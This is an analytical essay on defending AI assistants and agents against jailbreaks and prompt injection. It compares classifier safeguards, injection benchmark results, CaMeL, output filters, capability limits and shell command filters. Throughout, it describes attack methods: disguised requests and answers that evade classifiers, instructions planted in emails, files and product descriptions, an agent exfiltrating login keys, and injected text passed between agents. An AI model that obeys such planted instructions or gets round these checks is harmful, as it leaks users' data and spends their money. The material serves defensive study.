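In further testing, attackers exploited the use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it without the prompt. Such disguises make the model less capable. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy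 on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A jailbreak that produces wrong answers is less useful to someone making a weapon, though attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer alongside it as the model generates it. They later added a first check that uses less compute. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple calculation on activations that the protected model already produces. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

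| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

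The final system refuses one query in 2,000 and costs very little to run. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, which took them 30 hours to find.

The savings are better established than the gain in robustness because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the models protected, the bounty rules and the questions.

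The 2025 prototype achieved its striking result while refusing almost half of its traffic. The separate classifiers in this comparison had a low refusal rate, and attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions. Each jailbreak took 27 hours on average. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, but only with automated tools and a lot of effort.

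Anthropic's best results therefore come from a system that does more than filter inputs. It still checks the prompt separately, but the classifier can revise its result based on the answer, and the probe uses the model's internal activations.

### Why a few dangerous subjects are easier to filter

A policy against helping with chemical weapons concerns a subject that is usually the same whoever asks, and ordinary conversations are far from it. The worker who uses the office assistant might never write anything resembling a question about nerve agents, so a strict filter would rarely block her messages. It would block a chemist's messages more often, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions.

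The harm also lies in the answer, which gives the developer a second chance to catch it. And the attacker usually needs many good answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step of a process succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume that an attacker who does as well as their most successful participant gets full detail for 60% of steps and partial help for the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

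0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 20 independent steps, this attacker would succeed 0.5% of the time, compared with 36% for someone using an unguarded model. Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult, and Sharma and colleagues don't offer this calculation as a precise estimate. But it shows how a filter that misses some attacks could still prevent most of the harm.

The policy "Follow only the user's intent" has none of these advantages. The same words can be legitimate from one sender and an attack from another, as with the room-booking email. The attacker also needs to succeed only once, so a filter that lets through one email in a hundred may have failed completely if that email gets the model to send out the merger agreement.

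Sometimes the text contains nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step sent the employee's login keys to an outside server. Claude Code sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its classifiers and training are built around what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction.

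OpenAI also filters for particular dangerous subjects. It writes that its safeguards against hacking combine trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's activations as input. But OpenAI ran its published jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the production safeguards, so those tests don't measure how much protection the classifiers add.

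### Developers' figures for prompt injection

Many recent figures for indirect prompt injection come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company. The next table gives the estimated share of test scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
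| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

The Anthropic figures appear in Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's figures are from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The others come from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself.

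GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, so the table can't serve as a ranking. Gray Swan has more than one set of attacks, and a model's score depends on which one the tester used. A gap as large as the one between Opus 5 and Nemotron probably reflects a real difference, but the order of the top few models may not.

OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled against 1,810 selected attacks that Gray Swan had collected earlier in 2026. These attacks were static, so the result doesn't show how Astra would do against an adaptive attacker.

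In OpenAI's own test, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Successful attacks therefore became 18 times rarer, compared with only about three times rarer on Gray Swan's attacks. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra had been trained against similar attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary it released with the model, describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection but gives no rates.

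Microsoft's defences are harder to assess. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists them, including spotlighting, a detector called Prompt Shields, and FIDES, which controls where information can flow. Customers can't tell from a list how many attacks get through, and the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's detectors in 2025.

### How much comes from the filter

Most of these figures are for a model and its safeguards together, or it is unclear which safeguards were running. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, are an exception. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

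The safeguards therefore prevented a little over a quarter of the breaches, a much smaller reduction than the input classifier achieved on questions about weapons. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards, so the setting made more difference than the filter did.

Much of the recent progress seems to come from training. OpenAI attributes Astra's robustness to adversarial training with GPT-Red. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that it developed this automated attacker because people couldn't find weaknesses fast enough to keep up with its models. In the 15-attempt test, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was also less than half that against Opus 4.8, but the published rates don't separate the effect of training from that of any filters.

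Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study that compared training with filtering on one small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained the model to check before each action whether the action served the user's request. Existing attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Under one attack, the PromptGuard detector blocked a few more injections than the training did, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the detector discarded whole documents, including data the agent needed.

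Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded against trained models in up to 10% of 40 scenarios chosen because they were vulnerable. The same researchers found that training on more attacks can make a model less resistant. Up to 19 of 40 new attacks succeeded against a model trained on 7,132 successful attacks, compared with at most 11 against a model trained on 4,282 attacks from another tool. The larger collection seems to have contained many rewordings of a few tricks. A vendor's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks may therefore be weaker evidence of security than it appears.

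There is still a good argument for filtering what an agent reads. Anthropic points out that once a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so nobody reviewing it later would see anything wrong. Anthropic therefore prefers to check tool results as they arrive, despite the delay, and says a small, fast model can do this. Companies that run open models on their own servers may benefit most from such a filter, because several open models did badly in Gray Swan's tests and these companies get no safeguards from a hosting service.

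### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 9.5%. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic doesn't say whether its classifiers were switched on during the test.

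The table shows the same calculation for other models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If attempts were independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
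| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The first row is weak evidence of a difference, because Anthropic rounded the 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.05%, independent attempts would give 4.9%. But the reported rate is lower than independent attempts would give in every row, and for Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts the gap is far too large for rounding to explain.

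The most likely explanation for this is that some scenarios in a test are harder to attack than others. Otherwise, attackers who learn from their failures should do better than independent attempts would. Suppose nine in ten scenarios are immune to attack, and each attempt at the tenth has a 1% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has a 63% chance of having succeeded in the weak one and no chance in the others, so the average is 6.3%, close to what Anthropic reported. The average could never exceed 10%, however many attempts the attacker made.

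For a company whose product resembles the weak scenario, though, the relevant figure is 63%. The office assistant's owner can't work out from an average over many scenarios whether a stranger who sends 100 emails has a good chance of succeeding or none, so she would need to test the assistant itself, with its own tools and mail.

### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

In a December 2025 post by David C, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. It advised them to make attacks less likely and limit the damage, and suggested that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

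OpenAI similarly warned in the same month that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, after its own testing had uncovered a new class of attacks on its browser agent (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025). Anthropic writes that model-level protection, which includes classifiers as well as training, "will never be 100% effective".

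After Claude Opus 5 was released in July 2026, a headline in The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 the company's least prompt-injectable model so far (quoted in Willison, 2026). ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* has a longer version of the quotation, in which Cherny added that the success rate of injection attacks falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes that detect injections and with Auto Mode, which checks Claude Code's actions. Only the probes examine what the model reads, and Cherny didn't say how much each layer contributes.

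Cherny was describing measured rates, while the National Cyber Security Centre was describing what developers can guarantee, so their positions conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Schneier accepts both points. He considers prevention impossible in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases. The low rates may not last. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned in December that attackers had begun using long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

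## Enforcing policies on outputs and actions instead

When the worker asks the office assistant to send Maria the figures for Thursday's meeting, her request doesn't show whether the assistant will break the confidentiality policy. But the assistant's call to the mail tool specifies the recipient and the file, so ordinary code can check the recipient's address against a list of company addresses and refuse to send an attachment to anyone else.

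This rule holds whatever the model has read. An email might convince the assistant that the auditor has a new address, or hide an instruction in a form no filter can decode, but the resulting call still contains an outside address and an attachment. The rule also works when there is no attacker. If the assistant mistakes the confidential spreadsheet for the public one and tries to send it to the auditor, the code blocks the call. Similarly, a firewall that blocked every address outside the simulated network would have kept UK AISI's agents away from real people, whatever the agents believed about their targets.

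### Every way out of the company

The rule covers only email attachments. The assistant could still paste the file's text into a message or the notes of a calendar invitation, or share a link to the file. The EchoLeak attack sent data out in the URL of an image. Even an internal mailing list can include a contractor's private email address, so the code has to check the final recipients, not just the name of the list.

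A company can make this manageable by sending all outgoing traffic through one checkpoint that the assistant can't change. Separate checks in each tool are more likely to leave a gap, like the one Li and colleagues found when a file write that had been blocked succeeded through the command shell.

The rule also blocks attachments that the policy allows, such as a brochure that a customer asked for. If the company labels its files reliably, the code can block only the confidential ones. Otherwise, the software could ask the worker to approve each outside attachment, but enforcement would then depend on her reading every request carefully, even after she has seen many of them.

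### Checking replies for known secrets

Code can also check what a model writes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested this on a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. An attacking program sent ten prompts per round, scored the replies, and developed the highest-scoring prompts further. A reply scored 0.3 for each secret it contained, plus a little for the chatbot's name or a passage from the system prompt.

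The table shows how long each defence lasted before a reply scored at least 0.9, the equivalent of all three secrets.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input filter (pattern matching and a language-model detector) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Giving the system prompt a higher stated priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
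| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these together | Not reached in 500 |

Of the two remaining configurations, one had no defence and the other had every defence except the output filter. The evaluation gives only one breaking point for each defence, so the order may be partly luck. A short test would have been misleading, because most of the defences looked good at first and none in the table let through a score of 0.9 in the first 25 rounds.

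The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. In three more campaigns of 500 rounds each, it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The combination of all the defences did equally well in three campaigns of its own. (The evaluation gives 15,000 as the total for both, but its own run sizes make that the figure for each.)

The filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches, so a reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The evaluation acknowledges this. The result is good evidence that code can enforce the rule "never print this string", but it doesn't show that code can enforce "never reveal this secret", which is a rule about effect. The evaluation also comes mostly from Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

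The other defences also worked better together than would be expected from their separate failures. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. Leaking a single secret exactly scores 0.3, so no secret leaked in its exact form.

Exact matching works for a login token because a token is short, fixed and useless if someone changes a character. It works less well for a confidential contract. Code could block any reply that shares a long passage with the contract, but it would miss a summary and might block a harmless reply that quotes the company's standard terms.

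Developers can better protect tokens and passwords by keeping them out of the prompt and having a separate service use them on the model's behalf, as the evaluation also recommends. This doesn't work for a contract that the assistant has to read, so the company needs a check that still works after the model rewords it.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, regardless of its wording. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as a break from the previous two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

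Suppose the worker writes, "Find the new delivery date in the supplier's latest email and send it to the warehouse." Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the system would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the worker's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, gets a date from it, and sends the date to the warehouse. The planning model never reads the email.
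2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the mail tool and stores the email as a variable.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. It also keeps track of which values were computed from which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels. It then allows or refuses the call.

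An instruction planted in the email can make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program. The second model reads the email without tools, much like the sanitisers that extract only the fields a task needs, but here the separation also protects the plan.

The labels are meant to stop attacks that leave the plan unchanged. If the worker asks for a summary of the merger agreement to be sent to the address in Maria's latest email, an attacker who can forge that email can supply a different address. The program still runs the steps the worker wanted. Because the summary came from the agreement, its label permits only the agreement's readers, and the policy can block sending it to anyone else, even if the summary shares no words with the agreement.

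### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without CaMeL's policy checks. They ran 16 tasks three times each with no attack, then added nine attacks to every task. Some attack runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
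|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Planning before reading stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. In about two thirds of the pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Turning on the policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks.

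It would be risky for a company to leave the policy checks off on the basis of this table alone, because the attacks were static. An attacker who could guess the plan would target the data it uses, such as the account number in a payment, and only the policy checks protect against that. Garby and colleagues also designed a competing system. With only 16 tasks, the utility figures are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

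*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. The tests used five models, with no policies set. Over 949 test cases per model, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were too weak to show what CaMeL adds to the best models.

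On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before it knew what the tools would return. For example, if the supplier's email says the new date is in the attachment, an ordinary agent would open it, but a program with no step for opening attachments can't get the date.

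Some failures were harder to notice. When data for the requested machine or period were missing, an agent sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the program continued with the wrong data. Better models lost fewer tasks, so these losses may shrink as models improve, but a plan made in advance can't account for every unexpected situation.

Few controls on actions have been tested against adaptive attacks. In one small independent test, a control called Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one weak model and one attack. The case for CaMeL is based more on its design than on such tests, since the planning model can't follow instructions it doesn't receive.

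### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the planner from the data offers no solution when the data specify the steps. In one test by Garby and colleagues, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program to carry out whatever instruction the file contained. With the policy checks off, an attacker who had changed the file could control the agent.

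The system designed by Garby and colleagues has a similar weakness. It lets the planning model mark certain untrusted data as acceptable before anyone has read them, which allows some legitimate tasks to be completed that would otherwise be blocked. Two of 1,296 attacks on the system succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the exception for marked data, the system blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of a genuine bill. Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own published tests. One was also of this type, and Garby and colleagues attribute the other to a flaw in the benchmark's scoring.

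The labels can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. This second flaw could occur in an ordinary program, but an outsider would find the first hard to exploit because the planning model would have to write such a program without reading the attacker's text.

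The guarantee can also fail when agents send each other requests. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applications. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled it as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. OpenClaw lost the source of group chat messages in a similar way.

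All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark worked this way. The researchers fixed the problem by making agents pass data separately from instructions and having the interpreter check that they do. No attack then succeeded, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

A check before each action can block that action, but it can't ensure that a required action happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires an agent to resolve or pass on every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL has no natural way to express this policy. Their extension of CaMeL examines the program before it runs and rejects it if any path through it leaves a ticket open. The planning model then gets a description of the fault and can try again. The extension simplifies loops to keep the analysis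 finite, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

### Taking abilities away from the agent

A company can also limit what the assistant can do, which takes much less engineering. It can apply access rights when the assistant retrieves data, so that the assistant can open only what the worker using it may open. This doesn't stop an attacker from stealing that worker's files, but it protects everyone else's. The software could limit access further for each task. For example, to answer a question about a delivery, the assistant needs the supplier's contract but not the merger agreement.

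*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests such a limit on shopping agents that use AP2, a protocol for purchases made by AI agents. The agents looked up a customer's payment methods by email address. Text planted in a product description got them to look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of tests. The paper's defence ties each lookup to the current session, so the agent can't choose the customer. This blocked the attack with no false alarms.

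In a second attack, which succeeded in 56% of tests, the agent filled the cart with something other than what the customer had been shown. Simple checks comparing the cart with the displayed listing also blocked this attack with no false alarms. Neither defence required determining whether the product description was malicious.

A company can also avoid giving one agent all three of the abilities that Willison blamed for EchoLeak. Taking away any one of them makes the office assistant less useful:

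- Without a way to send data out, it can write drafts, but the worker has to send them. It also must not load outside images or open outside links.
- Without private data, it can answer general questions from customers, but it can't check a contract.
- Without untrusted text, it can work on the company's own files, but it can't read mail from suppliers.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper in which 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accept this kind of trade-off. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

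Dividing the abilities among several agents helps only if the company also controls the messages they send each other. For example, the agent that reads outside mail could be allowed to pass on a delivery date from a fixed list, but not a free-text summary.

### Filters on commands

Checks on actions can misclassify them, just as input filters can misclassify inputs. Coding agents often work through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, and some have a filter that compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns. But the shell processes a command's text before running it, so a command can match nothing on the list and still do something the list is meant to block.

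Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey, examined eleven popular open-source agents. Only five of the ten agents reported as flawed had a filter. Three of those filters failed broadly, and two stopped some of the attacks. The other five agents either relied on a person to approve commands or ran them in an isolated environment (a sandbox) that the user could switch off. Trade reports such as Paganini (2026), in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*, were therefore wrong to describe the result as a flaw that let attackers bypass the filters of all ten.

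For an attack to succeed, the model also had to produce the harmful command, and the software had to run it without asking anyone for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the live tests, refused direct requests but often complied when the command looked like a routine part of the project. Many developers turn off approval, especially for jobs that run overnight or on a server.

The filter that withstood testing belongs to the agent Continue. It splits a command into parts as the shell does before checking it, and prompts the user about anything it can't evaluate. In its default mode, it blocked or prompted the user about all 24 test commands. With automatic approval on, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, so the user provided much of the protection.

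This mismatch is easier to fix than the one between an input filter and a language model. A shell follows fixed rules, so a filter can interpret most commands the way the shell does, or reject any command that uses the complicated rules. A company can also run the check later, when the operating system opens a file or a network connection, because the wording of the command no longer matters at that point. In one of Adversa AI's tests, an agent ran a destructive command inside a disposable sandbox and the host computer was unharmed. A sandbox with an open internet connection could still leak any data inside it.

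### Policies with no action to block

Suppose the company's policy is that the assistant must give honest advice. The worker asks which of two suppliers is more reliable, and one of them has sent a brochure with false delivery figures. The assistant recommends that supplier without sending any file or calling a forbidden tool, and its recommendation might have been correct if the figures had been true.

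Code could check that the answer names an approved supplier or links to a source, but neither check would ensure that the advice was honest. A language model could judge the answer, but it would make mistakes, and the same brochure might mislead it. Amer and colleagues showed that even a check on the finished output can be exact only if some algorithm can decide every case.

Louck and colleagues measured a similar attack on shopping agents. The product description contained only a factual claim about stock or about how one product was related to another, with no instruction. In 73.3% of tests, the claim made the agent choose a more expensive item over the cheaper one. The checks that had stopped the other two attacks did not flag this one because the cart matched the listing exactly.

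Their defence can only show the extra spending to the customer and ask for approval. If the customer states a budget at the start, code can enforce that limit without interrupting her. This turns part of a vague policy into a number, but the agent can still choose a worse product within the budget.

The confidentiality policy has a similar gap. A rule on attachments and labels can keep the merger agreement inside the company, but the assistant might reveal the merger by telling a journalist that Maria is in Oslo on Thursday. The company could have someone approve every message to an outsider, but that would take considerable time, and that person would have to know why Oslo matters.

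### What input filters can still do

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares input filters to web application firewalls, which inspect traffic to websites. A company may use both a firewall and parameterised queries, because the firewall stops many crude attacks before they reach the application and the queries protect the database from those the firewall misses.

An input filter can reduce the number of attempts in the same way. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and 0.2% of them get past the checks on actions, causing an average of two breaches a year. A detector that removed 90% of the emails would lower this to one breach every five years, provided the emails it missed were no more dangerous than the rest. The benefit would be smaller against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

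Filtering matters most where no later check applies. If a detector finds text aimed at AI systems in the supplier's brochure, it can warn the worker before she relies on the assistant's advice, but it will miss a false delivery figure in an ordinary sentence. Louck and colleagues include a scanner for product descriptions in their defence, but they treat it as a secondary signal and rely on the checks of the cart and the payment lookup.

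A detector can also raise alerts without blocking anything. The company could then review an alarm only if the assistant attempted a forbidden action in the same task, instead of reviewing all 9,999 false alarms in the earlier example of 1,000,000 documents. If each document belonged to a separate task, and one harmless task in 200 led to such an attempt whether or not the detector had flagged the document, the company would have about 50 false alarms to review. It would still need to investigate blocked actions that had no alarm, since the detector may have missed the cause.

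Finally, a filter can preserve evidence by saving the emails it flags. When the mail tool refuses to send a file, its log records what the assistant tried to do but not why. The saved email, with its sender and time of arrival, could show where the instruction came from and help the company find the same text in other mailboxes. It would be even more useful after an attack that succeeded and left nothing suspicious in the log.

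Once the checks on actions enforce the policy, the company can also use a more lenient detector, so the worker loses fewer legitimate emails.
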